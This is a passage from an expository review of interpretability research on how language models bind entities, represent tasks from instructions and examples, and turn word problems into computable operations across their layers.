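The change is more gradual than this suggests. Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much α has to change for the share to go from 10% to 90%. This width shrank steeply between about 21% and 42% of the network's depth, and slightly earlier in the part of the state along the two countries' lens directions than in the rest. For each pair, they then chose the α at which the sentences were evenly balanced on average. In early layers, nearly every state was close to the midpoint. Halfway through the network, the part along the lens directions was close to one country or the other in most sentences, while much of the rest was still in between. The rest split into two groups only in later layers.

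Only the sentence differed between trials with the same pair and blend, so the sentence must have determined which country the model settled on. This would be expected if the model chose the reading that better fits the context. However, the sentences were not designed to favour either country, and the experiment does not show that the chosen country fitted the sentence better. A network that pulls any unfamiliar vector towards the nearest familiar one would also produce a sharp threshold. It would help to repeat the test with sentences that clearly suit one country, for example by mentioning its capital, and check whether the threshold shifts in that country's favour.

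### Linking properties to the right things

A model can interpret every word of "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" correctly and still mix up who loves what. Keeping such pairs together is called entity binding. Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that models give both members of a pair the same internal tag, as *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recounts. Later work suggested that the tag records the order of the pairs. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), earlier analyses found that this order information forms in the middle layers at the tokens for the paired items, then moves to the last prompt position.

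Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order is only part of the explanation. One of their prompts lists "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. Another lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the state at the last position from the Ann prompt into the Tim prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer reveals what the copied state contained:

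| Content of the copied state | Answer in the Tim prompt |
|---|---|
| The place in the list (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |

All three kinds of answer occurred in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 pairs in the list, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last pairs. In the middle of the list, it relied more on the name and the pointer. Position alone explained only about 20% of its answers there, and many of the others came from neighbouring pairs.

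The model needs the pointer because it reads from left to right. For the question "Who loves tea?", the state at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", which comes later. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) notes that such an early state can still serve as an address for what follows. To check that the copied state held a pointer and not the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second prompt whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the first. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the state at the usual layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later, after retrieval.

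They then predicted the model's choice by giving each pair i in the list a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_name · [i = n] + w_pointer · [i = r]

Here p, n and r are the places in the list indicated by position, name and pointer. N is a bell curve that is wider for places in the middle, and each bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, these predictions scored 0.95 on average. Predictions from position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating all pairs as equally likely.

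How much a model relies on each cue depends on its design. Enouen and Galhotra (2026) compared 22 models in *Shifting Mechanisms*. Each of the 13 that use the standard rotary position encoding in every layer relied more on position than any of the 9 hybrids, which vary the encoding between layers. In smaller models trained under matched conditions, the design also affected retrieval. A hybrid without position encoding in the layers that see the whole text was much better than the standard design at collecting several values stored under one key (81% against 35%). It was worse at picking one key out of four similar ones (57% against 85% when the keys shared two of their four words).

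A model also has to update its bindings when a text describes a change. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) found a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that passes on the updated binding and uses it when a question is about the thing that changed.

### Lookup and choice among readings

Entity binding does best on the four tests. The model builds a record of who goes with what, and researchers can redirect its answer by editing the retrieval cues. The pairings can be arbitrary, so memorised answers don't explain the success. Yet the model is quite literally looking up an entry, by address or by content. It combines several cues to find the right entry but doesn't need to consider alternative meanings of the text.

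Assembling a word from its fragments is closer to recognition than to problem solving. It produces an intermediate representation that affects the next prediction, but the experiments cover only words the model already knows. Longer words need more layers because the signal has further to travel, not because the model has more readings to compare.

Grammar provides the best evidence that models choose among hypotheses. The inside-outside algorithm compares candidates by how well they explain the whole sentence, much as Hobbs and colleagues' account of interpretation requires. Parley's models also needed more depth when the tree shape varied, which is the kind of extra work the fourth test is meant to detect. But the algorithm computes sums in a fixed order, without the trial and error a person uses on a hard puzzle, and the evidence for extra depth comes from models trained on one artificial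 grammar.

Even if grammatical analysis is a form of inference, it may not use the same mechanisms as reasoning about a problem. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest lens directions from Claude's middle layers, the model could still judge whether sentences were acceptable and extract answers from a passage, but its accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero. Working out which words belong together and who loves what also doesn't determine what the user wants done with that information.

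## How the model works out what it is being asked to do

The right response to the word "France" may be "Paris", "French" or "Europe", depending on the task set in the rest of the prompt. A prompt may state the task, as in "Map a country to its capital city", or only give examples of it, as in "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, France →". Researchers use the term in-context learning when a model picks up a task from such examples with no change to its weights. Examples are convenient for experiments because researchers can replace every word in them without changing the task.

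### Tasks as vectors

In 2023 two groups found that models condense a series of examples into a vector that researchers can extract and reuse. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". They proposed that the lower layers turn the examples S into a vector θ, and the upper layers apply θ to the query x:

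θ = A(S)

answer = f(x; θ)

An ordinary run does not enforce this division, because the final arrow can attend to both the examples and the query at every layer. Hendel and colleagues therefore ran the examples with a dummy query, "Plum", and saved the state at the final arrow after L layers as a vector, θ. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's state at layer L with θ. θ was computed without the real query, and the second run did not include the examples, so any information about the task in that run had to come from θ.

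They tried this with seven models and 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a capital. The procedure kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy of normal prompting, whereas the query alone reached only 10 to 20%. It worked best at an intermediate layer, and that layer was similar in LLaMA models of different sizes. Even when the prompt gave examples of the past tense, inserting the vector for "-ing" forms made the model produce the "-ing" form 95% of the time. Read with the logit lens, the vector for capitals gave "capital" and "cities", but also "Paris" and "Madrid", so it seems to mix a description of the task with typical answers.

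Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring this information to the last prompt position. They first recorded each head's average output ā over prompts with good examples of a task. Next they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the pairs no longer demonstrated the task, and set one head at a time to its average:

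effect(head) = p(correct | shuffled examples, head output = ā) − p(correct | shuffled examples)

GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has 448 attention heads. The ten with the largest average effect are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of these ten heads for a given task and called the result a function vector.

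Adding a function vector at the last position of prompts with no examples, about a third of the way up the network, raised GPT-J's accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only queries that the models could answer when given ten examples. Function vectors also worked in ordinary prose. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x in 0.3% of cases without the antonym vector and 68% with it. Adding a vector in the late layers had little effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a procedure in the layers above the one where it is added, rather than supplying the answer itself. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes another way to build function vectors, based on how far each attention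 head's output departs from its predicted average, so the idea does not depend on one method of choosing heads.

Information about the task is spread across more positions before it reaches the last one. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B that identified the task perfectly from the last token of the last example, but replacing the state there, or at the first token of the query, never made the model switch tasks. This is compatible with the 2023 results, since neither token is the last prompt position. Replacing the states at all the example answers at once worked for some pairs of tasks. When the prompt demonstrated repeating a word and these states were replaced at layer 8 of 28 with states from a capitalisation prompt, the model produced the word in capitals in 94% of trials. Replacing the states at the example inputs did not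 make the model switch tasks, and by layer 16 even replacing those at the answers hardly worked.

But the average over all 56 pairs of tasks was only 17%, and small differences in format mattered. For example, capitalising a word did not transfer to capitalising a word and adding a full stop. Cheng and Zhang conclude that models encode templates for the output, not abstract tasks. That is a strong conclusion to draw from simple tasks in small models, and it fits poorly with a vector that produces antonyms in the middle of a sentence. Their results do suggest that what researchers extract as "the task" includes the form of the answer.

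Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, give better evidence that a rule can have a form independent of its content. The sequences "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share the pattern ABBA but no words. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to recognise such patterns in one vocabulary and tested it on another. It did best on what the middle layers add to the residual stream, where the identity of the visible word was harder to recover. Unlike Hendel's and Todd's insertions, the probe does not show that models use this information.

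### Instructions compared with examples

If a model represents the task itself, an instruction and a set of examples should lead to the same vector. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 50 simple tasks, mainly with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The paper adapted Todd's procedure to instructions by replacing the shuffled examples with uninformative text, such as passages from Wikipedia or instructions for other tasks.

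This produced instruction vectors that worked. In the best models, adding one to a bare query raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But these vectors came mostly from different heads than the vectors built from examples. The 20 most important heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had seven in common in the 3B models and four in the 8B models. Two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is small but above chance. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone. Part of that gain may come from a stronger intervention, since adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models.

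Davidson and colleagues also compared four stages in the training of OLMo 2, an open model. Vectors from examples worked at every stage, including the base model, which had only learned to predict text. Vectors from instructions were weaker in the base model and improved as the model learned from sample responses and then from preferences between responses. The researchers then inserted instruction vectors from fully trained models into the corresponding base models. In three cases, the base model did nearly as well as the trained one. These base models could evidently carry out the tasks already, but were worse at turning the wording of an instruction into a usable representation. Interpreting a request and executing it are therefore separable abilities for such tasks.

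Instructions and examples may still lead to a common representation later in the network. Davidson and colleagues examined only attention heads, and the heads that both kinds of prompt used had more similar outputs in later layers. Examples also show what form the answer should take, but a short instruction often doesn't, which is why the researchers dropped several classification tasks. Format mattered a lot in Cheng and Zhang's experiments, so it could explain some of the remaining difference between the two kinds of prompt.

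### When the model no longer needs the request

In *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) located the same process by a different method. They gave models an instruction, five examples and a sentence to translate, and blocked all attention to the instruction and examples from a chosen layer upwards. If the translation is still good, the sentence's own positions must already contain enough information about the task.

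In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, quality jumped from almost nothing to almost normal within a few layers. The model no longer needed the request after about layer 16 when translating into French and layer 13 when translating into English. That point came around layers 15 to 20 of 30 in BLOOM 3B and around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo 2.7B. When attention to the sentence itself was blocked, quality recovered slowly and often reached its normal level only when the block began a few layers from the end. The models therefore need access to the sentence for much longer than they need access to the request.

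It is less clear whether the model has finished interpreting the request by then. Attention might carry the information across in a fairly raw form, leaving later layers to work out what it implies. The experiment also provides little evidence that harder interpretation takes extra work. More examples should make a task clearer, but changing the number given to GPT-Neo and BLOOM hardly changed the layer at which quality levelled off. Translation may be too easy to recognise for the number of examples to matter.

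### Prompting as inference about the task

How could a model get from a few examples to a task? One answer is that it infers which task would have produced them. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of their study, trace this view to Xie and colleagues (2021). They describe it as the idea that in-context learning locates a task the model has already learned in training. In Bayesian terms, for tasks t, examples S = (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n), a query x and an answer y:

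p(t | S) ∝ p(t) · p(y_1 | x_1, t) · … · p(y_n | x_n, t)

p(y | x, S) = Σ_t p(y | x, t) · p(t | S)

The first line multiplies how common each task is by how well that task explains each example. The second line averages the answers the tasks would give, weighting each answer by how probable its task now is.

Suppose there are only two tasks, copying a word and giving its past tense, with starting probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Either task yields its correct output with probability 0.9, and copying yields a past-tense form by mistake with probability 0.01. The example "cut → cut" fits both equally well, so the probabilities stay where they were, and the chance of answering "sing" with "sang" is

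0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.01 ≈ 0.23

Now add the example "go → went". The weight for copying becomes 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075 and the weight for the past tense 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. Dividing by their sum gives the past tense a probability of 0.97, and the chance of "sang" rises to

0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.01 ≈ 0.87

An instruction can be treated the same way. If "Give the past tense" is 100 times as likely to introduce past-tense pairs as copied ones, it also raises the probability of the past-tense task to 0.97, without any examples.

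This account resembles Hobbs and colleagues' account of interpretation, with low probabilities in place of high penalties. Neither explains how a network finds the best interpretation. The model could store the result in a task vector, but none of the insertion experiments shows that a network compares possible tasks. Davidson's finding of separate heads for instructions and examples does not refute the account, since evidence from the two could travel by different routes and still favour the same task.

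### Locating a skill and learning one

A stronger claim is that a prompt *only* helps the model find a skill it already has. The evidence for this is good on familiar tasks. In Todd's experiments, GPT-J answered 39% of queries correctly after examples with shuffled answers, compared with 5.5% after no examples. If the model had learned the task from those pairs, it should have learned the wrong thing. The shuffled examples still showed the format and the right kind of answer, which was apparently enough for the model to guess many of the tasks.

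Sia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training a small adjustment to a single layer of Llama 3.1 on up to 800 pairs of sentences. The model began to translate into French without any instruction, though so few sentences could hardly have taught it the language. The adjustment worked best in layers just before those where the model recognises the task. They also found that the sharp jump in quality depends on how well the model can do the task. It appeared when StarCoder2, a model specialised in programming, wrote code, but Llama 2, which writes code poorly, improved only gradually as the block moved up.

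Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that a prompt only triggers an old skill. Todd and colleagues found that adding two function vectors could, to some extent, make a model perform a combination of the two tasks. Forty basic tasks allow 1,560 ordered pairs, and a model need not have practised each of them in training. The finding shows that the network can execute a combination that researchers supply, but not that it can construct one from a prompt. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that the task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, the model builds the vector from those examples, though the vector could still trigger an old skill.

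Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, go further and argue that reading a prompt has the same effect as changing the model's weights. The idea is easiest to see for a single matrix W in the feedforward block. Let a be the vector that reaches it when the model sees only the query, and a′ the vector when the examples come first. Then

W a′ = (W + ΔW) a, where ΔW = W (a′ − a) aᵀ / |a|²

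Processing the query with the examples is thus equivalent to processing it without them, using slightly different weights. Dherin and colleagues suggest that this may explain how models learn patterns they never saw in training. But the equation holds for any text that changes a, including text that only indicates which familiar task to perform, so it is not by itself evidence that the model has learned anything new.

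Small transformers trained on numerical problems provide a clearer case. Hendel and colleagues describe research in which such models, trained from scratch to fit a line to the points in a prompt, worked roughly as gradient descent would, by making successive corrections. There are infinitely many possible lines, so the model cannot have stored a separate skill for each. The Bayesian formula still applies, with an integral over slopes instead of a sum over tasks. Bayesian inference and gradient descent need not conflict as accounts of in-context learning, although the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists them as separate perspectives.

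Much of the disagreement therefore concerns how many tasks the model can choose from. Choosing between copying and the past tense is recognizing a familiar type of task, even if the model weighs the evidence carefully, whereas working out a slope it has never met is closer to solving a problem. The earlier version of Sia and colleagues' paper cites a suggestion by Wei and colleagues (2023) that models shift from recognizing tasks towards solving problems as they grow. Most of the experiments on task vectors used models of at most 70 billion parameters and tasks with one-word answers, so they provide little evidence about how the largest current models handle an unfamiliar request.

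### The same passage under different questions

A request can also change how a model processes the text that follows it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same short passage after one of two questions. One asked for the next word, which depends on a property of the text such as its tense, and the other asked the model to name that property.

One passage called for an adjective as the next word. When asked for that word, Claude answered "unacceptable", and the Jacobian lens did not rank "adjective" among its top ten words at any position in the passage. When asked which part of speech would come next, Claude answered "adjective", and related words appeared in the lens at three positions while Claude was still reading. The same pattern held for tense and four other properties, including British spelling and tone. Claude's next words always fit the property, so it must have used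 the information under both questions, but the question affected whether the property's name was readable with the lens.

These are individual examples, but a larger control experiment supports the distinction. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, and ran similar tests with tense, part of speech and capital letters, using 24 texts for each. The instruction made the imagined property much more prominent in the lens. A probe for the property itself, with the lens directions removed, hardly responded to the instruction, although it responded strongly to text that really had the property. The instruction added the concept of Python, for example, without making the model represent the code as Python throughout.

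Another experiment tested whether the added concept matters for the answer. Claude read passages with lines of roughly equal length and had to continue the text, say how many characters a line contained, or give the first letter of that number. Numbers appeared in the lens for the last two tasks but not when Claude continued the text, even though it broke its lines at about the right width. The researchers then replaced any number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties. For one passage, this changed the reported count from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but didn't move the line breaks. Results were similar across 11 passages. Claude can use a line's length without representing it as a number, and whether it forms that number depends on the task.

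## Turning a worded problem into one that can be computed

Most tasks that researchers have extracted as vectors are familiar mappings, such as from a country to its capital. A mathematical word problem is harder because the reader must work out which operations apply to the situation it describes. Bobrow's STUDENT wrote equations for a problem before solving them. Cheng and colleagues studied whether a language model goes through a similar stage when it answers immediately, and whether its mistakes come from that stage or from the arithmetic.

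### Testing formulation and calculation separately

They divide the work into formulation, which turns the story into an expression, and calculation, which turns the expression into a number. In one of their problems, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The model gets the problem in four forms:

| Form | What the model receives | Correct answer | Average gain from chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
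| Full problem | The story with 12 and 50 | 10 | 62.8 points |
| Calculation | 12 × (50/60) | 10 | 58.7 points |
| Numerical formulation | The story with 12 and 50 | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 points |
| Symbolic formulation | The story with x dollars and y minutes | x × (y/60) | 6.7 points |

The problems came from GSM8K, a standard collection of school math problems that take two to eight steps. When answering immediately, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters made more errors in calculation than in either kind of formulation. The last column, which averages the four largest models, shows that written reasoning helped mainly with the arithmetic. It raised the symbolic formulation scores of the two largest, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, by little more than one point.

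A wrong final number is therefore poor evidence that a model has misunderstood a problem. But when answering immediately, Llama-3 8B gave a correct symbolic expression for only 45.7% of the problems, and Qwen2.5 32B for only 76.8%. On SVAMP, a collection of one-step problems, even the small Llama models calculated well, often better than they formulated, so much of the difficulty on GSM8K must come from having to carry out several operations at once.

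The comparison also gives formulation an advantage. An expression is several tokens long, and the model runs the whole network again for each one, but in the calculation test it has to produce the number straight away. Bare expressions don't completely isolate calculation either, because accuracy also varies with the form of the problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama-3 8B the same multiplications in different forms, and it got 75% right in ordinary notation, 97% as Python code and 65% as word problems.

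### From the operation to the answer in Llama-3 8B

A model that can formulate and calculate when asked to do each separately may still solve the full problem another way. To check, Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last prompt position as the models solved simple problems with numbers up to 50. They tracked the scores of operator words such as "+" and "add", of the two numbers, and of the answer.

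Suppose Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, is given a problem about someone who has 5 apples and buys 3 more. In the lower layers, the lens shows signs of arithmetic operators in general but does not distinguish addition from subtraction. At layers 13 and 14, attention brings the right operation to the last position, and the gap between the scores for "+" and "−" widens. At layers 15 and 16, attention brings in the numbers 5 and 3. From layer 18 on, the feedforward blocks calculate the answer, 8.

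Activation patching gave the same sequence. With pairs of problems that differed only in the operation, the copied state began to restore the original answer at layer 13. With pairs that differed only in the numbers, the effect of attention rose at layers 15 and 16, and the effect of the feedforward blocks peaked at layer 18. Attention brings the operation to the last position at layers 13 and 14, so the model may have worked it out in earlier layers, at the words of the story.

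The order was the same in two other models. In Qwen2.5 7B, the operation appeared at layers 18 to 20 and calculation began at about layer 22. In Qwen2.5 14B, the operation appeared at layers 29 to 32 and calculation began at about layer 36. Naganna and colleagues add evidence that calculation depends little on how the problem is written. In Llama-3 8B, a probe at the last position could first read the answer reliably at layer 19, whether the problem was in symbols, code or words. The model still added and subtracted almost normally when the researchers left only a few hundred feedforward neurons per layer unchanged from layer 16 upwards, the same ones for all three forms, and overwrote the rest with average values.

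They also took problems that the model had solved as code or words but failed in symbols, and copied the activity of these shared neurons from the solved version into the symbolic one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. However, some of the copied neurons were in layers where the answer is already present, so the intervention may have supplied the answer instead of repairing the calculation.

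### Moving "x − y" into another problem

If the last position holds first the operation, then the numbers and then the result, copying its state at different layers should have different effects. Cheng and colleagues tested this by copying the state from a problem that requires 5 + 3 into one that requires 11 − 7. Copying at layers 13 and 14 made the answer 18 more likely, which is the first problem's operation applied to the second problem's numbers (11 + 7). From layer 15 onward, the probability of 18 fell and the probability of 8, the first problem's answer, rose. By layer 18, the model gave 8 a probability close to 1.

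In a further test, Cheng and colleagues used a first problem with no numbers. Someone has x apples and gives away y, so the correct answer is "x − y" and the next token is "x". They copied the state at the last position into a run on a second problem, which requires 5 + 3. From layer 13 on, the copied state made 2 more likely and 8 less likely, and at layer 15 the model's answer changed to 2. The 2 could not have come from the first problem, and the text of the second still described an addition, so the model must have taken subtraction from the copied state and applied it to 5 and 3. The effect was nearly the same when the two stories were unrelated, and it also occurred with multiplication and division.

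This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation. The copied state differs from both the wording and the answer, it works across different stories, and changing it makes the model give the correct answer to the changed problem. It also combines with new content, though this only means applying one of four very familiar operations to a new pair of small numbers.

The representation may still contain less than understanding the problem would require. In the subtraction problems printed in the paper, the first number is always the one to subtract from, so a state that meant only "subtract" would be enough, without any record of who gave what away or what the question is. The experiment also doesn't compare plain and convoluted descriptions of the same calculation, so it doesn't show whether a harder text takes more work.

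### Problems with several steps

Llama-3 8B solved only 16.5% of the two-step problems, so Cheng and colleagues studied those only in the Qwen models. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, criticise the earlier work for its artificial one-step problems and for leaving out written reasoning. They examined Llama-3.3 70B on variants of GSM8K problems. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each:

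R = (x − y − z) · u

R = (16 − 3 − 4) · 2 = 18

Qu and Gomes split the process into four stages, in which the model drops the details of the story, plans the operations, fills in the numbers and calculates. In this 80-layer model, they place the ends of these stages at layers 22, 36, 40 and 80. At the position just before the answer, the accuracy of a probe for words such as "Janet" and "ducks" fell from 78% to about chance at layer 22. The numbers became readable at layer 40, and the answer emerged gradually after that. These measurements come from problems that the model solved when answering immediately, and it solved only 24% of problems that way.

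Qu and Gomes could not train a probe for the plan, because a problem can have many equivalent expressions. Instead, they paired problems that had the same numbers but differed in that one needed an extra operation. They replaced the states at all the question's tokens in the longer problem with those from the shorter one, and let the model write out its solution. Below layer 22, this made the longer problem's correct answer as unlikely as it was for the shorter problem. By layer 36, the replacement had only about a fifth of that effect. They infer that the plan is complete by then. The test shows more directly that information about which operations the question needs has already reached later positions.

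Disabling parts of the network gives stronger evidence linking these layers to planning. Qu and Gomes switched off 297 attention heads in layers 23 to 36 on problems that the model normally solves with written reasoning, and accuracy fell to 2%. Switching off the same number of random heads elsewhere left accuracy at 98%. Annotators then read samples of the failed solutions without knowing which heads were off. With the heads in layers 23 to 36 off, 91% of the sampled failures showed that the model had read the problem correctly but used the wrong operations or left some out, compared with 10% with the random heads off. In one problem, fog spreads across 3 miles of a city every 398 minutes, and the model has to calculate how long it takes to cover all 42 miles. With the 297 heads off, the model calculated the time per mile but then answered 398 minutes for the whole city.

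Two smaller models showed the same four stages. In Qwen2.5 14B, planning ended at layer 31 and the numbers arrived at layer 37. Cheng and colleagues had found the operation at layers 29 to 32 and the start of calculation at layer 36, so the two studies agree closely despite using different problems.

### Cue words

A model could choose "+" because "buys" often goes with addition, without representing what happens to the apples. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) call this "direct translation", a shortcut from numbers and keywords to an equation. Some of Paige and Simon's subjects did the same when they wrote an equation for an impossible collection of coins. The shortcut often works on school problems. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a finding that older AI systems still correctly answered 60 to 80% of the problems in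 two collections after researchers removed the question from each one.

Cheng and colleagues' problems allow the same shortcut, since many of the pairs differ mainly in a verb. In one example, a disk has x gigabytes free, someone saves y gigabytes of photos, and the question is how much space remains. The answer is x − y, but "saves" may suggest an increase, and the paper lists the problem under addition. Correctly labelled problems of this kind would make a good test of whether the state at layers 13 and 14 reflects the verb or the situation.

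Strohmaier and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, up to GPT-5, on problems where translating the words directly into arithmetic gives the wrong answer. For example, if Steve has four planks of 2.5 metres, he can saw only eight planks of 1 metre from them, not ten, because he can't join the leftover half-metre pieces. The reasoning model o3 solved all 213 standard problems in each of five attempts, but it gave ordinary numerical answers to 29% of the nonsensical problems without comment. On a set of classic trick problems, the share of acceptable answers rose from 51% for GPT-3.5 to 80% for GPT-5.

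Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that the models have mastered a superficial procedure and do not build a model of the situation. They argue partly that a language model only produces likely next tokens, so its output is the whole process. The patching experiments contradict this, because they change the answer by editing a stage that never appears in the output. The behavioural evidence is stronger, but it has another possible explanation. Schoolchildren often calculate an absurd answer because they think they are supposed to give one, and the models may be doing something similar. A further 16% of o3's answers to nonsensical problems included a comment on the oddity but still went on to a calculation.

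Qu and Gomes found where in the network misleading wording causes errors. They added to each problem a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. When the model wrote out its reasoning, this clause lowered accuracy from 95% to 78%, whereas a neutral clause containing the same numbers lowered it only to 90%. Replacing the states of the misleading question with those of the neutral one fully restored the probability of the correct answer up to layer 22, but hardly at all by layer 36. The model plans its operations between these layers. Doubling the output of 134 of the planning heads corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for random heads.

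The wording can thus push the model towards the wrong operations even when the model goes through orderly stages. A model may pick "subtract" by association with a cue word and still represent the operation separately from the words, in a form that applies to any numbers. Cue words are a less likely explanation when nothing in the wording indicates which facts matter.

### Working out which quantities are needed

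Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, built problems of this kind. They trained small models of the GPT-2 type, mostly with 12 layers, on nothing but artificial word problems. Each problem states relations among as many as 28 quantities, in random order, and asks for one of them. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small. Stripped of its story, a very simple case looks like this:

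X = 3 + 2

E = 3 + X

Y = X + 2

What is Y?

The shortest solution computes X and then Y. E is irrelevant because Y does not depend on it, but the model has to trace the relations back from the question to find that out. The model learned from solutions that contained only the necessary steps, and it wrote out its own solutions. It solved 99% of new problems of the kind it had trained on and almost never computed a quantity it did not need. It also solved most problems that required more steps than any in its training. The harder set of problems allows at least 90 trillion solution patterns, and the test problems used patterns that the training set did not contain, so memorised solutions cannot explain the results.

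Ye and colleagues then trained probes to test what the model had computed before it wrote the first step. After the question, the probes identified which quantities the answer required, usually with well over 90% accuracy. Before the question, they already identified with about 99% accuracy which quantities depended on which others, including those that turned out to be irrelevant. No training solution had listed these dependencies. When the model computed something unnecessary, the probe had wrongly classified that quantity as necessary in 51 to 83% of cases, depending on the type of problem, so many of these errors were predictable before the model had written anything.

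In early layers, the probes accurately identified necessary quantities only if these were close to the one in the question. For quantities up to eight steps away, the probes became accurate only in later layers. A network with 16 layers also solved longer problems than one with 4 layers and twice as many parameters. These results are the best evidence so far that a model passes the fourth test, which is that it should do more work when a prompt is harder to interpret. If the model only recognised a type of problem, there would be little reason for distant quantities to take more layers than close ones.

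The probes do not establish, however, when the model worked out which quantities were necessary. To probe for a quantity, Ye and colleagues added its name to the end of the text and ran everything through the network, so the model may have determined whether the quantity was necessary only when it processed the name. A comparison with an untrained network shows that the trained weights contributed the information, but not when they did so. The short solutions are independent evidence of planning, although the model needs to identify only one necessary quantity to begin a solution. Ye and colleagues did not edit the internal states to see whether the solution changed, and they decline to claim that their findings apply directly to large models such as GPT-4.

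Still, the study makes it harder to separate formulation from calculation. A record of which quantities depend on which is a problem representation, much like STUDENT's set of equations. But in STUDENT, the part of the program that solved the equations also decided which quantities to use. If the probes are right, Ye's model does this part of the solving before it writes or calculates anything.

### When the structure is hard to find

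On harder mathematics, written reasoning no longer helps mainly with arithmetic. In *The Missing Primitive*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that used long chains of thought on 182 very difficult problems. The models had to solve each problem, state its key idea without solving it, and solve it after being told the key idea. The key idea might be a quantity that stays constant, or a way to restate the problem as a simpler one.

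Knowing the key idea raised accuracy by 18 to 30 points. GPT-5.4 improved from 67% to 87%, and Qwen3.6-27B from 53% to 79%, although Qwen could state the idea on its own for only 25% of the problems. Across all the models, 84% of failures were on problems where the model had also failed to state the idea.

This reverses Cheng and colleagues' result, but the two findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues used school problems, which have a simple structure, and immediate answering left the models little room for calculation. In the later study, the models had plenty of room to calculate, but the structure was hard to find. Telling a model the key idea also reveals part of the solution, especially since the researchers had the worked solutions when they prepared these ideas. Ideas that GPT-5.4 produced from the problem alone helped less, raising the accuracy of three other models by 12 to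 16 points.

Xing and colleagues also looked at problems that Qwen3.6-27B solved even though it had been unable to state the key idea in advance. The idea often appeared about a quarter of the way through its reasoning, after a first attempt that didn't use it. The man with the tea-ceremony puzzle similarly found the right reading of a sentence only after the wrong one had left him with no possible move. When Qwen had to state a key idea first and then solve the problem with it, its accuracy fell from 53% to 41%. Systems that fix the formulation before passing it to a separate solver may lose accuracy in the same way.

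## Which layers carry the reasoning

In the experiments on word problems, models chose their operations in the middle layers, but most prompts contain no arithmetic. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a more general role for these layers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that the middle layers hold a small set of concepts that the model uses for many kinds of reasoning, while most of its processing of text does not use them. If they are right, researchers can test whether a given part of reading a prompt depends on those concepts.

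### Early, middle and final layers

Gurnee and colleagues measured 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way up the network. They compared how the Jacobian lens's word directions are arranged relative to one another at different layers. They found three blocks of layers: roughly the first third of the network, a long middle block and a short final one.

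Other measurements changed at about the same boundaries. Below layer 38, the lens scores were close to random noise. Between layers 38 and 92, they peaked sharply on a few words, and the top word often stayed the same over several neighbouring positions, as a topic or an intermediate conclusion would. In the last few layers, the top word was usually the token the model was about to produce.

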